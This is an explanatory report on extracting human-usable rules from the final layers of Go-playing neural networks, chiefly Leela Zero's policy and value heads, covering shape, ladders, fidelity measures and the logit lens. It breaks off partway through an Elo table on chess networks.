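# Extracting human-usable rules from the final layers of a Go-playing neural network

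## Go networks, good and bad shape, and ladders

Go is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the grid than the other. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol by four games to one, and the strongest players since then have been programs built around a neural network. A neural network is a long calculation whose millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. In Go, the network takes in a position and outputs a score for every possible move, without reasons, so a player who wants to know why a move is good has to work it out from the moves that follow.

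Extracting rules from a Go network means recovering some of those reasons from the numbers inside it, in a form that a person can apply at the board. The final layers, the last stages of the calculation, are of particular interest because by then the network has been able to combine information from every part of the board. Shape and ladders make good test cases because shape concerns stones that touch or nearly touch, while the success of a capture in a ladder can depend on a stone on the far side of the board.

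### The rules and a few terms

Black moves first, and stones don't move after they are placed. Stones of one colour that touch along a line form a group, and each empty point next to a group is one of its liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an opposing group, that group is removed from the board. No move may recreate an earlier position. This rule matters most in a ko, where the players could otherwise capture and recapture a single stone forever. The player who has just lost the stone must play elsewhere before retaking, ideally making a threat so large that the opponent has to answer it. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts its stones and the empty points they surround, and White adds compensation for moving second, called komi, which is often 7.5 points.

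Players name points by a letter from A to T (without I), running left to right, and a number from 1 at the bottom to 19 at the top. A lone black stone on D4 has four liberties, at C4, E4, D3 and D5. If White holds C4, D3 and D5, the stone is in atari, meaning it has one liberty left and White can capture it by playing E4. Black can run by playing E4 first, which makes a two-stone group with liberties at E3, E5 and F4. Strong players count the moves an opponent would need to capture a group, not just its liberties. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the attacker has to connect a stone before filling one of them safely.

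An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. Suppose Black has stones on A2, B2, B1, C2, D2 and D1, and white stones surround them. The group's two liberties, A1 and C1, are both eyes. White can fill neither, because a white stone there would have no liberties and would capture nothing, so the group lives permanently. Some eyes are false, meaning the opponent can attack part of the wall around them and force the owner to fill them in. David Wu, who wrote the open-source Go program KataGo, gives the usual rule of thumb in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*: an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it, and real otherwise. Rules extracted from a network would ideally have roughly this form, with a short condition that a person can check by looking at the board and a conclusion that follows from it. The rule fails in some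 cases, notably for groups that form a ring.

### The empty triangle

Shape is the local arrangement of stones, judged by how efficiently they work together. The standard example of bad shape is the empty triangle, in which three stones of one colour form an L and the fourth point of the square is empty. For example, black stones on D5, D4 and E4 form an empty triangle if E5 is empty.

The waste is easiest to see with the stone on D4 removed. The stones on D5 and E4 touch only diagonally, yet White cannot separate them with one move, because if White plays D4 or E5, Black connects at the other. The stone on D4 therefore makes a connection that Black already had, and it adds little else. It raises the pair's liberties from six to seven, while a stone on F4 would have raised them to eight and extended Black's position further to the right.

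The move at D4 is wasteful only if E5 is empty. With a white stone on E5, it keeps Black connected. Even with E5 empty, strong players will make the triangle when a fight depends on that one extra liberty. "Avoid the empty triangle" is therefore a rule with a condition and some exceptions, and players know the exceptions mostly by feel. Wu, himself a strong amateur, told Go Magic that he plays mostly by quick pattern recognition, with some reading (working out sequences of moves in one's head).

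### The ladder

In a ladder, one side chases a group along a diagonal and leaves it a single liberty after every attacking move. For example, suppose White has a stone on D4 and Black has stones on C4, D3 and E3. Black plays D5 and puts White in atari. White runs to E4, which gives the group two liberties, E5 and F4. Black takes F4, White runs to E5, Black takes E6, White runs to F5, and Black takes G5. The moves continue up and to the right in a staircase because White never gets more than two liberties and Black removes one each turn. In the top right corner, White has no room left to run, and Black captures the whole group.

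If White also has a stone on Q16, twelve lines to the right of D4 and twelve lines up, the staircase runs into it. When White reaches Q15, the fleeing stones connect to the one on Q16, and the group has three liberties, so Black can no longer capture it. The stone on Q16 is called a ladder breaker. The failed chase also leaves Black with a string of separated stones that White can attack two at a time.

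This ladder, starting from D5, takes 23 moves by each side before White reaches Q15. A human beginner soon learns to skip most of these moves and look along the diagonal. The value of Black's move at D5 depends on a stone far outside the fight, so a rule based only on the stones around D4 would give the same answer in both positions and be wrong in one of them.

### From board to move scores

The running example in the rest of this report is the largest Leela Zero network. Leela Zero is an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. The Leela Zero project stopped in 2021, but the network is still available, and its design is about as simple as that of any strong Go network.

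Leela Zero takes a position as 18 planes, each a 19 by 19 grid of zeros and ones. Eight planes mark the stones of the player to move, at the present turn and the seven before it, and eight do the same for the opponent. The history is included largely because of ko. The last two planes give the side to move: one is all ones when Black is to play, the other when White is. They are needed because komi depends on colour, and the other planes distinguish only the player's own stones from the opponent's. AlphaGo Zero had a single colour plane, with ones for Black and zeros for White. Since these networks fill the space beyond the edge of the board with zeros, that plane showed the edge only when Black was to move, which slightly favoured Black. Leela Zero's extra plane removes this bias.

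A first convolution turns the 18 planes into 256 channels, each a 19 by 19 grid of numbers. A convolution computes the new value at each point from the 3 by 3 square around it, across all channels, using the same weights everywhere on the board. A network that learns a shape in one place can therefore detect it elsewhere, except near the edges. But it has to learn rotations and reflections separately, such as an empty triangle that opens to the upper right and one that opens to the lower left.

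Then comes the residual tower, a stack of 40 identical blocks. Each block holds two 3 by 3 convolutions and a skip connection, which adds the block's input back to its result. If x stands for the 256 channels entering a block and f for what the two convolutions compute, the block puts out

ReLU(x + f(x))

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The block edits the channels and leaves most of what was there in place, so something computed in block 5 can still be present in block 40. One convolution has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights, or 589,824, and the eighty in the tower come to about 47 million, which is very nearly the whole network. A single position produces 256 × 361 = 92,416 numbers after every block. Those are the numbers in which anyone extracting rules has to find something a person would recognise.

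Two small output networks, called heads, take the tower's final channels as input. The policy head produces 362 raw scores, called logits, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results gives probabilities, so a move whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The value head produces one number between −1 and +1, where +1 means that the player to move is expected to win. Both heads contain layers in which every output depends on every point of the board. "Final layers" here means the last blocks of the tower and both heads.

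### Search is a separate procedure

Only a separate program, Monte Carlo tree search, looks ahead by trying out moves. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of moves, preferring those with a high policy score or good results so far but sometimes trying neglected ones. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network and uses the resulting value to update the average for every move in the line. Leela Zero's training repeated this up to 1,600 times per move, and people who run the program in real games sometimes allow millions of repetitions. The search then usually plays the move it visited most.

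The program trains on games it plays against itself, searching at every turn. As *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) summarises, the policy learns to match the distribution of moves that the search arrived at, and the value learns to match the outcome of the game. A better network improves the search, which supplies better targets for the next round. Search suggests an improved move at every turn, so training doesn't have to identify which of the many moves in a won game led to the win. The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with an engineer who rebuilt AlphaGo from scratch, gives this as the reason the method is efficient. Wu explained to Go Magic that the value head learns more slowly and with more noise in a plain setup, because a whole game yields only one final signal about who won.

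The policy's training target is a list of how often the search tried each move. Anything the search found, such as that a ladder failed or that a group had only one eye, reaches the network only through its effect on those frequencies. If the network has learned anything like a rule, it did so because the rule helped predict the frequencies, and the rule need not take a form that a player would use.

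### How far information travels

A 3 by 3 convolution moves information by one point in any direction, including diagonally. Each block has two convolutions, so it moves information by two points. Counting the network's first convolution as well, a value after block k can depend on stones up to 2k + 1 points away, measured as the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances. Opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart, so information needs nine blocks to cross the board, since eight reach only 17 points.

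| Pair of points | Steps apart | Blocks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two adjacent stones of an empty triangle | 1 | 0 (the first convolution is enough) |
| Centre of the board and an edge | 9 | 4 |
| The white stone on D4 and the ladder breaker on Q16 | 12 | 6 |
| Opposite corners | 18 | 9 |

These are hard limits, so no analysis of Leela Zero can find the stone on Q16 affecting D4 in block 5. The network may not use a distant stone until much later than the limits allow, and a calculation that has to go across the board and back needs 18 blocks. Every block from the ninth of the forty onward can in principle draw on the whole board, so a whole-board judgement found in block 38 need not have originated there. The skip connections could have carried it for thirty blocks. Reading the final layers shows what information the network has available when it chooses a move, but finding where a judgement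 first formed requires analysing earlier blocks.

KataGo departs from this scheme. Wu told Go Magic that the AlphaZero design had no component that could take in the whole board at once, and that adding one was among the first things he tried. His examples were a ko in one corner, which depends on threats in the others, and a player who is behind, who should take more risks. KataGo uses global pooling, which computes summaries such as a channel's average and maximum over all points and makes them available at every point within a single layer. Such a summary can convey how many ko threats there are, but it is less suited to conveying that a stone is on exactly Q16 and not on the point beside it. Depth seems to matter even with pooling. KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that a 6-block network offered there has too few layers to take in the board at once (by the arithmetic above, six blocks reach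 13 points) and may be unusually weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races.

Transformer blocks remove the limit. In the design that Ju and colleagues tested, each board point becomes a token, a list of numbers describing that point, and an operation called attention lets every token draw on every other in one step. D4 can then receive information from Q16 in the first block that uses attention. The effect on playing strength depends on how the blocks are arranged. Ju and colleagues trained six-block networks on the small 9 by 9 board and played each of them against four older KataGo networks. The all-convolutional network won 54.6% of its games and the all-transformer network won 39.9%. The best network, which won 60.8%, repeated a pattern of two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block. Starting with a transformer block followed by four convolutional ones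 gave 43.9%, which they take as a sign that a network should extract local patterns before it combines distant ones. Speed probably accounts for some of the all-transformer network's deficit. Every network had two seconds per move, but the all-transformer network took 8.1 milliseconds per evaluation, compared with 3.1 for the all-convolutional one, so it could search far less.

### Leela Zero or KataGo

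The reason to study Leela Zero instead of KataGo, which is stronger and still being trained, is the difference in their inputs. Besides the stones, KataGo receives the number of liberties of groups, the points that ko forbids, and the results of a separate ladder calculation, including whether a move catches something in a ladder. Wu added such inputs to speed up learning, but they interfere with the experiment. If a channel in KataGo activates for working ladders, the network is most likely passing along the ladder result it received as input.

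Leela Zero receives only the stones and the side to move, so it had to learn anything it represents about liberties, eyes or ladders from those. It does distinguish working ladders from broken ones, at least in simple cases. The contrast with KataGo, which receives ladder information as input, is less sharp for other kinds of knowledge. KataGo's liberty input gives the literal count, but the network must still learn how many moves a capture would really take. None of the inputs Wu added identifies empty triangles. KataGo is therefore a reasonable subject for studying shape but a poor one for studying ladders.

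A drawback of choosing Leela Zero is that the strongest programs no longer use its design. According to KataGo's update log, a 60-block network took over self-play in January 2022. Networks of 18 nested blocks followed in 2023. Each nested block contains smaller blocks, so the simple formula no longer gives the distance from the number of blocks. Version 1.17.0, of 29 July 2026, was the first official release to support transformer models, which are described in the log as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The first transformer joined the main training run on 25 August, and in the autumn of 2026 the strongest network with a reliable rating was a transformer with 11 blocks and 768 channels. According to an entry of 15 September, the transformers are probably still weaker than they should be because of problems in training. It is an open question how much of what researchers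 learned from Leela Zero's forty convolutional blocks applies to these networks.

A three-game match in Seoul in July 2026 made it a little clearer how strong KataGo is next to the best humans. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played with a two-stone handicap, which means that Black starts with two stones on the board, a lead of about 18 points. He lost the first game (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*), won the second by 4.5 points (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*), and won the third by 11.5 points on 21 July, winning the series 2–1 (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Many had predicted a worse result for him, and some analysts had thought that a human might need six stones.

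Shin had said before the match that humans cannot beat AI in an even game, and afterwards he told The Korea Times that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with two stones. The match ended eight days before the transformer release, so it does not measure the new networks' strength. The conditions also held KataGo back somewhat. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reports that Shin had five hours a game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

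Even 20 seconds is reportedly enough time to search 26,000 variations, and Shin faced the network combined with this search. The network alone is much weaker. In 2022 KataGo's policy without search played at roughly the level of a top-100 European player, which is strong by amateur standards but well below Shin's level. Rules extracted from the network's final layers would describe how it plays without search.

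## What counts as a rule extracted from a network

A rule extracted from a Go network has a condition that a person can check on the board and a stated effect on one of the network's outputs, either a move's logit or the value. The condition can take several logical forms. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, gives the basic format as IF x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND x₅ THEN o₁, where each x is a true-or-false fact about the input and o₁ is one of the network's possible answers. The rule of thumb for false eyes, which requires two of four diagonal points, is an M-of-N rule in the review's terms. Written in plain ANDs and ORs, the same rule needs six clauses, one for each pair of diagonal points, so a rule's length depends partly on the notation.

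A rule's effect has to be defined more carefully in Go than in most of this literature, which deals largely with networks that sort inputs into a few classes. Adding 5 to all 362 move logits leaves every probability the same, so an effect on a logit has to be a difference from another move's logit. For example, a rule might be that a move making an empty triangle has a logit 2 lower than a comparable move that doesn't, which makes it about one-seventh as likely. For the value, the effect is a difference between two positions. If adding a white stone on Q16 lowers Black's value by 0.4, Black's estimated chance of winning drops by 20 percentage points, since the value runs from −1 to +1.

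A statistical model of human play had this form long before AlphaGo. Coulom's *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* describes each move by its features, such as capturing something or being next to the previous move, and gives every feature a strength. A move's strength is the product of its features' strengths, and its probability is that product divided by the total for all legal moves. This is the policy head's formula, with a move's logit equal to the sum of the logarithms of its features' strengths. Coulom fitted the model to 652 games between strong players. Extending a group that the opponent had just put in atari got a strength of 11.37 if the group was not in a ladder and 0.70 if it was, so being in a ladder lowers the move's logit by 2.8. The model assumes that the features' effects add up on the logit scale, which Coulom calls a very strong assumption.

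### Fidelity, coverage, simplicity and use

Fidelity is how well a rule predicts what the network does. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the word because researchers often use it to mean agreement with the training data instead. Coverage is the share of cases to which a rule applies. Simplicity is usually a count of the rules and of the conditions in each. Usefulness to a person is harder to measure, and a short rule can be useless. For example, "the logit rises when channel 117 is above 0.3" has one condition, but no player can check it. Testing whether a readable rule improves anyone's play requires experiments on people.

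These demands conflict. *NN2Rules* (2022) converts a whole network into a list of rules, so the full list always agrees with the network. A shorter list is easier to read but agrees less often, although in the paper's tests the first few rules accounted for most of the fidelity. Those tests used small datasets on subjects such as income and contraception. A Go board has 3³⁶¹ (about 10¹⁷²) arrangements if each point can be black, white or empty, and a complete list for a network with 47 million weights would almost certainly be too long for anyone to read.

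The conflict has already come up in Go. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) reports that an earlier method for extracting shape patterns from a value network usually produced patterns with many stones, which were hard to learn from, and looks for simpler ones. A large pattern may also hardly ever appear in a game, even if it fits the network very well. For example, a pattern that fixes the contents of 12 points is one of 531,441 possible arrangements of those points.

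Short rules can describe many parts of a network well without covering all of it. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello, a simpler game than Go. They fitted small decision trees to its neurons, the individual numbers computed inside it. In one late layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons.

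Rules that look fine separately may also contradict each other. Suppose one rule gives every empty triangle a probability under 1%, and another gives over 50% to any move that saves a large group. Some moves do both, and no probability for such a move can satisfy both rules. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* calls such a set contradictory and treats it as proof that the extraction went wrong. The usual repair is to add an exception, which makes the rules less simple. Stating effects as average differences in logits avoids the contradiction, but the rules then no longer determine a move's probability in any one position.

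### When the network is wrong about Go

Fidelity is agreement with the network, including its mistakes. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo with a program that solves certain endgames exactly. On 22 difficult problems, a strong 18-block network without search found a correct move 58% of the time. KataGo also did badly in some simple endgames, and Husna and Müller report that it often prefers a simple capture to a move worth slightly more. "Prefer the capture" could therefore describe the network accurately in these endgames but be bad advice for a player who is half a point ahead.

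Whether a move counts as a mistake depends on the standard. In 345 easier positions, where the solver could identify the move that gained the most, the same network always chose a move that preserved the best possible result, but chose the most valuable move only 73% of the time. These choices would satisfy a player who wants to win, but would teach some errors to a player learning the relative sizes of endgame moves. Checking whether a rule is good Go therefore requires evidence from outside the network, such as an exact solver, a deep search or games between strong players.

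Predicting moves accurately also does not ensure good play. The top-ranked move in Coulom's model matched the move played in 34.9% of test positions, a better rate than most earlier pattern-learning programs achieved. But a program that always played the top-ranked move was, in his words, "a terribly weak Go player", because it mixed good-looking moves with huge blunders. Rules that match a network on average could also play badly, since a few positions decide most games.

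### Predicting the output and describing the computation

A rule can match the network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network produces them. Suppose Leela Zero gives low scores to empty triangles. It might have a channel that detects them, or it might only estimate how many liberties a move adds. In the earlier example with black stones on D5 and E4, a rule about triangles and a rule about liberties would both favour F4 over D4, and would agree in most other positions.

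El Mekkaoui and colleagues call an extraction method pedagogical if it uses only the network's inputs and outputs, and decompositional if it extracts rules for the units inside the network. Pedagogical methods can tell the two explanations apart only by using positions where they imply different outputs, such as one where the triangle adds as many liberties as the alternative. With access to the internals, researchers can test a rule more directly by changing the numbers that supposedly represent it and checking whether the output changes as the rule predicts.

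Singh and colleagues ran such a test on their Othello network. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, so a diagonal may make a square legal in one position and a row may make it legal in another. The researchers zeroed the neurons whose rules matched one line. In positions where that line made the move legal, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, averaged over the 48 squares outside the centre. Where a different line made the same square legal, this happened in 8% of cases, which shows that the damage was not equal for all moves on that square. The rules describe part of the computation, but the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in two thirds of the cases where the matching line made it legal, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has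 other mechanisms they haven't found.

### Moves the network doesn't play

Rules about what a network avoids are the easiest to get wrong. Evidence of avoidance can look stronger than it is, as when someone collects every available empty-triangle move from a large set of positions and finds that the network gives 92% of them a probability under 1%. (All the percentages for this network are invented.)

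However, the probabilities in a position add up to 100%, so at most 100 moves can get 1% or more. In Coulom's test games, choosing uniformly among the legal moves gave each one an average probability of about 1 in 243. With 243 legal moves, at least 143 must get less than 1%, whatever the network has learned. Strong networks give most of the probability to far fewer than 100 moves, so suppose that this one gives less than 1% to 97% of random legal moves, which leaves about seven with 1% or more. Empty triangles would then seem *more* popular than other moves, since 8% of them reach 1%, compared with 3% of moves in general.

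The explanation is that an empty triangle needs two of the player's own stones close by, and such places are often in the middle of a fight, where the next move is likely to be anyway. In Coulom's model of human play, a move directly beside the previous one has about 20 times the strength of an otherwise identical move on the far side of the board. A fair comparison uses matched moves. These are other legal moves in the same position that don't make an empty triangle but are about as close to the previous move and to the stones of both colours, and are alike in whether they capture something or escape from atari.

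| Moves (invented figures) | Under 1% | 1% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 97% | 3% |
| Moves that make an empty triangle | 92% | 8% |
| Matched local moves | 70% | 30% |

Only the last row shows avoidance. A local move that makes an empty triangle reaches 1% about a quarter as often as one that doesn't. The 1% cutoff is crude because it treats 0.9% and 0.0001% alike. The average difference in logit between each triangle and its matches is a better measure, and it is also the number the rule has to include. Taking the matches from the same position addresses a problem Coulom found with counting how often players choose an available pattern. A good local move may go unplayed for a hundred turns because there is always a bigger move elsewhere.

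Moves can be matched too closely. An empty triangle is bad partly because it adds few liberties, so comparing it with moves that add equally few removes some of the effect the comparison is meant to measure. Matching on liberties makes sense only for the narrower question of whether the network penalises triangles for some further reason.

Every rule about moves not played needs a control of this kind, because in each position the network plays one move and leaves more than two hundred unplayed. If its moves were spread evenly over the board, "The network does not play on the K line" would be right about 95% of the time, since the line has 19 of the 361 points. This rule is worthless, even though it is simple, has high fidelity and applies to every position. Rules about moves the network does play are less prone to this problem. If a condition picks out a single move and the network plays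 it 20% of the time, that is far above the chance rate of 1 in 243, although location can inflate this figure too.

### Filan's challenge

In 2021, Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, challenged people to know everything that the best Go bot knows about Go. Extracting single rules is a modest goal by comparison. The best public bot was then KataGo, but participants had to keep up with its successors. Filan offered a "silver medal" for understanding any bot that had been the best at some point from 2021 on. He thought people needed to understand advanced neural networks in general, and that Go was a good place to start because the bots plan ahead, so finding a few pattern detectors would not be enough.

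He suggested two signs of success. Someone who had succeeded could predict how the bot would respond to an unusual strategy, such as copying its moves, without trying it out. They could also write a new program that played just like the bot without copying all the numbers.

Much of the discussion was about the word "know". Some commenters doubted that it applied to a neural network. Others thought it did but said the challenge needed a definition, and one proposed the test of predicting every move the bot makes without running a copy of it. Filan replied that he meant knowledge in the form of propositions, and that someone with all of it could pass the test, perhaps with the help of a program they had written themselves. He conceded that he should probably rewrite the post, but also said that finding a satisfactory definition was what he had in mind.

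Another objection was that complete knowledge might require being the bot, or nearly so. One commenter gave the example of the ponnuki, the diamond of four stones left after capturing a single stone. A person can learn that the shape is valuable and that certain stones nearby make it less so, but working out its exact value in a given position might take almost the same calculation as the network's. Filan said he basically agreed. He answered the more general point, that often the only way to find out what an algorithm does is to run it, by saying that the challenge concerned one bot, not all algorithms, and that an inexact description would satisfy him if it captured the relevant details.

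Some commenters wanted a weaker goal. One imagined a system that could correctly explain any game, move or principle as the bot understands it, since nobody could hold all of that in mind. Filan suggested it might nearly be enough for a Go professional to know everything the bot does, and he bet one could. The commenter then asked whether the bot's knowledge would fit into a one-year training course for professionals. Filan did not claim the original goal was realistic. He expected it to take a "massive heroic effort", and thought such efforts sometimes work.

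A narrow rule avoids much of this dispute. A measured gap in logits between empty triangles and matched moves is the same whether or not Leela Zero *knows* that empty triangles are bad. The rule need not cover most positions, and it can give just the direction and rough size of an effect that the network computes exactly. A rule about the network without search also avoids the question, raised in the discussion, of whether a bot knows something it would find out only after more calculation.

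Two other objections to Filan's challenge also apply to narrow rules. One commenter suggested that much of a bot's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features that can't be written more briefly. If the network judges shape that way, any rule short enough for a player to use will have poor fidelity. Another commenter pointed out that the same training with different random starting numbers would produce a bot of similar strength that often chose different moves. A rule found in one network may therefore be specific to that network, which is why El Mekkaoui and colleagues list agreement across training runs as a separate measure of quality. Checking this for Leela Zero would mean looking for the same rule in a network from a separate training run.

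## Reading the policy and value heads from their weights

A rule about moves has to describe a difference between logits, so the calculation that produces the logits is a natural place to look for such rules. In Leela Zero, that calculation is short enough to inspect weight by weight, as Haoxing Du did for the 40-block network in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023).

### From 256 channels to 362 logits

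The policy head works in two steps. The first is a convolution that covers a single point instead of a 3 by 3 square. At every point, it computes two weighted sums of the 256 channel values, each with its own set of weights, which produces two 19 by 19 grids. In the AlphaGo Zero design, which Leela Zero copies, a ReLU then sets negative numbers in the grids to zero. The second step is a linear layer, which computes each of the 362 logits as a weighted sum of all 722 numbers in the two grids.

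The linear layer has 722 × 362 = 261,364 weights, while the first step has only 512. Du plotted the linear layer's weights and found that they look like two identity matrices side by side. The logit for a move such as D4 is therefore roughly the sum of the two grids' values at that point, multiplied by a constant. The layer could combine information from the whole board, but the residual tower has already done that for ordinary moves. Du takes this as one sign that the network uses its weights inefficiently.

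One of the two grids is shifted down by a row, so the number for D4 is at D3 and the number for Q16 is at Q15. This frees the grid's top row for another purpose but leaves no room for moves on the bottom line. The other grid lines up with the board.

A channel's contribution to a grid at some point is its weight multiplied by its activation, which is the number the channel has at that point. If a_c(p) is the activation of channel c at point p, the logit of a move at p is approximately

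logit(p) ≈ Σ u_c a_c(p) + Σ v_c a_c(p↓)

where the sums run over the 256 channels and p↓ is the point one row below p. The weights u_c and v_c belong to the aligned and the shifted grid, and here they include the constants from the linear layer. The formula leaves out fixed terms that are the same in every position. Networks of this type also rescale their channels during training, which is called batch normalization, but a program can absorb the rescaling into the weights once training ends. Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology*, which documents a related chess program, describes weights that already include it.

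Because of the ReLU, the formula holds only when both sums are positive. For moves the policy head scores very low, both sums may be negative, and the head then gives those moves nearly the same score even if one sum is far lower than the other. Anyone studying such moves should therefore compare the sums before the ReLU as well as the logits.

For example, in the earlier position with black stones on D5 and E4, playing D4 makes an empty triangle and playing F4 extends along the row. The numbers below are invented.

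| Source of the contribution | Weight | Activation for F4 | Contribution to F4 | Activation for D4 | Contribution to D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 166, at the move's own point | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Channel 24, one row lower | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| A channel with a negative weight | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| All other channels together | | | 0.9 | | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 4.0 | | 1.6 |

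The totals differ by 2.4, so F4 is about 11 times as likely as D4. Channel 166 accounts for 1.2 of the difference, channel 24 for 0.6, and the last two sources for 0.3 each. Anyone with the weights can make such a table for any two moves in any position, without training another model.

### Channels 166 and 24

Du sorted the channels by weight. Channel 166 has the largest positive weight for the aligned grid, and channel 24 has the largest for the shifted one. After the last block, both look like the policy. Channel 166 is high where the network is about to recommend a move, and channel 24 shows the same pattern one row lower. The other channels with positive weights also highlight the top moves.

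The channels with negative weights mark illegal moves, mostly onto occupied points and occasionally ko violations, since the rules Leela Zero trained under let players capture their own groups of more than one stone. Du describes no negative channel that marks a legal move as bad. If Leela Zero scores empty triangles lower than comparable moves, the reduction is probably already included in channels 166 and 24, rather than applied by the head as a separate penalty that someone could identify.

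Leela Zero's policy head is unusually easy to read, and this kind of accounting is harder in chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies a Leela Chess Zero transformer in which a move's logit depends only on the final numbers at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. The head multiplies the two sets of numbers together, so a channel's contribution at one square depends on the numbers at the other, and no channel has a fixed weight like those in the table. The convolutional version of Leela Chess Zero begins its policy head with a 3 by 3 convolution, which mixes neighbouring squares once more before the head scores the moves.

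### A prediction about passing

Passing is the only move that doesn't correspond to a point on the board, and its logit has its own 722 weights. Du found that the largest are on the top row of the shifted grid. The network apparently uses that row to store how good passing is, and shifts the rest of the grid down so that moves on the top line don't interfere with it.

The aligned grid also has a small, uneven influence on passing. Its third row from the bottom counts for more than any other part of the board. Nothing about Go would explain this, since the game is the same when the board is rotated. If the weights do work this way, a position with many attractive moves on that row should get a higher pass probability than the same position rotated or reflected so that those moves lie elsewhere.

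Du built such a position and compared four equivalent versions of it. The probabilities of ordinary moves looked essentially the same in all four. The pass probability was two to three times as high in the version with the attractive moves on that row, a logit increase of about 0.7 to 1.1. Du admits that the positions are fairly artificial, and they all belong to one family. Still, this is a good test of the reading, because it confirmed a mistake predicted from the weights that nobody would have thought to look for by watching the network play.

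The rule "Passing is more likely when the good moves are on the third row from the bottom" would then accurately describe the network in such positions but be useless to a player. A researcher can guard against such rules by testing each candidate in all eight rotations and reflections of the board, because an effect that appears in only some of them is a quirk of the network.

Du could not explain how the information about passing gets to the top edge, or why the network learned to use an edge rather than the corners, which players use even less. One reader of the post suggested giving a future network extra space outside the board, so that such information wouldn't have to share space with the moves.

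### The value head

The value head first combines the 256 channels into a single 19 by 19 grid, which Du calls the value board. A linear layer turns the value board's 361 numbers into 256 value features. A second linear layer adds up the value features with positive or negative weights, and the tanh function squeezes the total to between −1 and +1.

Of the 256 value features, six raise the value, 49 lower it, and the other 201 have no real influence, with weights below 0.0000001. If the points of the value board were coloured like a chessboard, the features that raise the value would depend mainly on one colour and those that lower it on the other. Du describes this as two checkerboards offset by one column.

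This makes the value board hard to read point by point. D4 and E4 are neighbours, and a strong black position usually affects both, but on the value board one point stores evidence for the player to move and the other stores evidence against. The number at Q16 therefore doesn't show how much a stone there is worth, and measuring that still requires comparing two positions. The channels that feed the value board are also less helpful than those in the policy head, because their weights are more evenly spread and none stands out as channel 166 does.

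The checkerboards have no known cause. Researchers had seen similar patterns in networks that generate images and attributed them to convolutions that skip points as they move across the grid. Leela Zero has no such convolutions, and Du knew of no earlier case of checkerboards in a network without them.

The final tanh also affects how to state a rule about value. One of Du's example positions has a value of −0.938 with White to play, or about a 3% chance of a White win. Adding 0.5 to the total before the tanh, which is about −1.72, raises the value by only 0.10, while adding 0.5 in an even position raises it by 0.46. A ladder breaker that adds the same amount to the total in two games could therefore seem nearly five times as important in one as in the other. Rules about value should either give their effect before the tanh or apply only to games that are about equally close.

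### Earlier blocks through the final head

The policy head can also take the channels from an earlier block as its input, skipping the blocks after it. This technique is called the logit lens, and researchers first used it on language models. It gives a full set of move probabilities for every block, whereas the network normally produces them only after the last one.

The reason to expect this to work is that the skip connections allow channel 166 to have a similar meaning in block 20 and in block 39. (Block numbers from here on follow Du's numbering, which runs from 0 to 39.) The ReLU at the end of each block could have prevented this, but Du found that most channels keep their role for many blocks, and some for the whole tower. Several hold the positions of one player's stones from beginning to end. A few change roles partway through, when a block writes a large negative number into a channel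 and the ReLU resets it to zero.

After block 0 the output already resembles a Go board, though not yet the final policy. By block 10, in the two positions Du shows, the brightest points are roughly the moves that the final policy rates most likely. But the output is noisy, and it doesn't become very similar to the final policy until after block 30. Du measured the similarity with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over 50 positions from real games. This divergence is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

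These two observations are compatible. Suppose the final policy gives one move 90%, and the lens at block 10 gives the same move 20% and spreads the rest over fifty others. The top move is the same, but the divergence is large. The divergence alone therefore doesn't show that the top move is settled only after block 30. The evidence that it is settled early is also thin, since it comes from looking at two boards.

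Du applied the same measure to channel 166 by itself, with one adjustable scaling factor for each block. The channel is already active only on empty points in block 0. As a control, Du gave the average of all 256 channels its own scaling factors, to check that the scaling wasn't producing the match. The network therefore builds up channel 166's final contribution over many blocks.

### The logit lens in chess

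Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested the lens more thoroughly on the chess transformer that Jenner and colleagues had studied. The network has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It rescales its numbers after every step, so the researchers couldn't send an early layer's output straight to the head. They kept the rescaling but replaced the later layers' contributions with zeros. They then had the resulting policies play each other, from one using the input alone to the complete network, and computed Elo ratings. A 400-point lead in Elo means an expected score of about ten to one.

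| Policy taken after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
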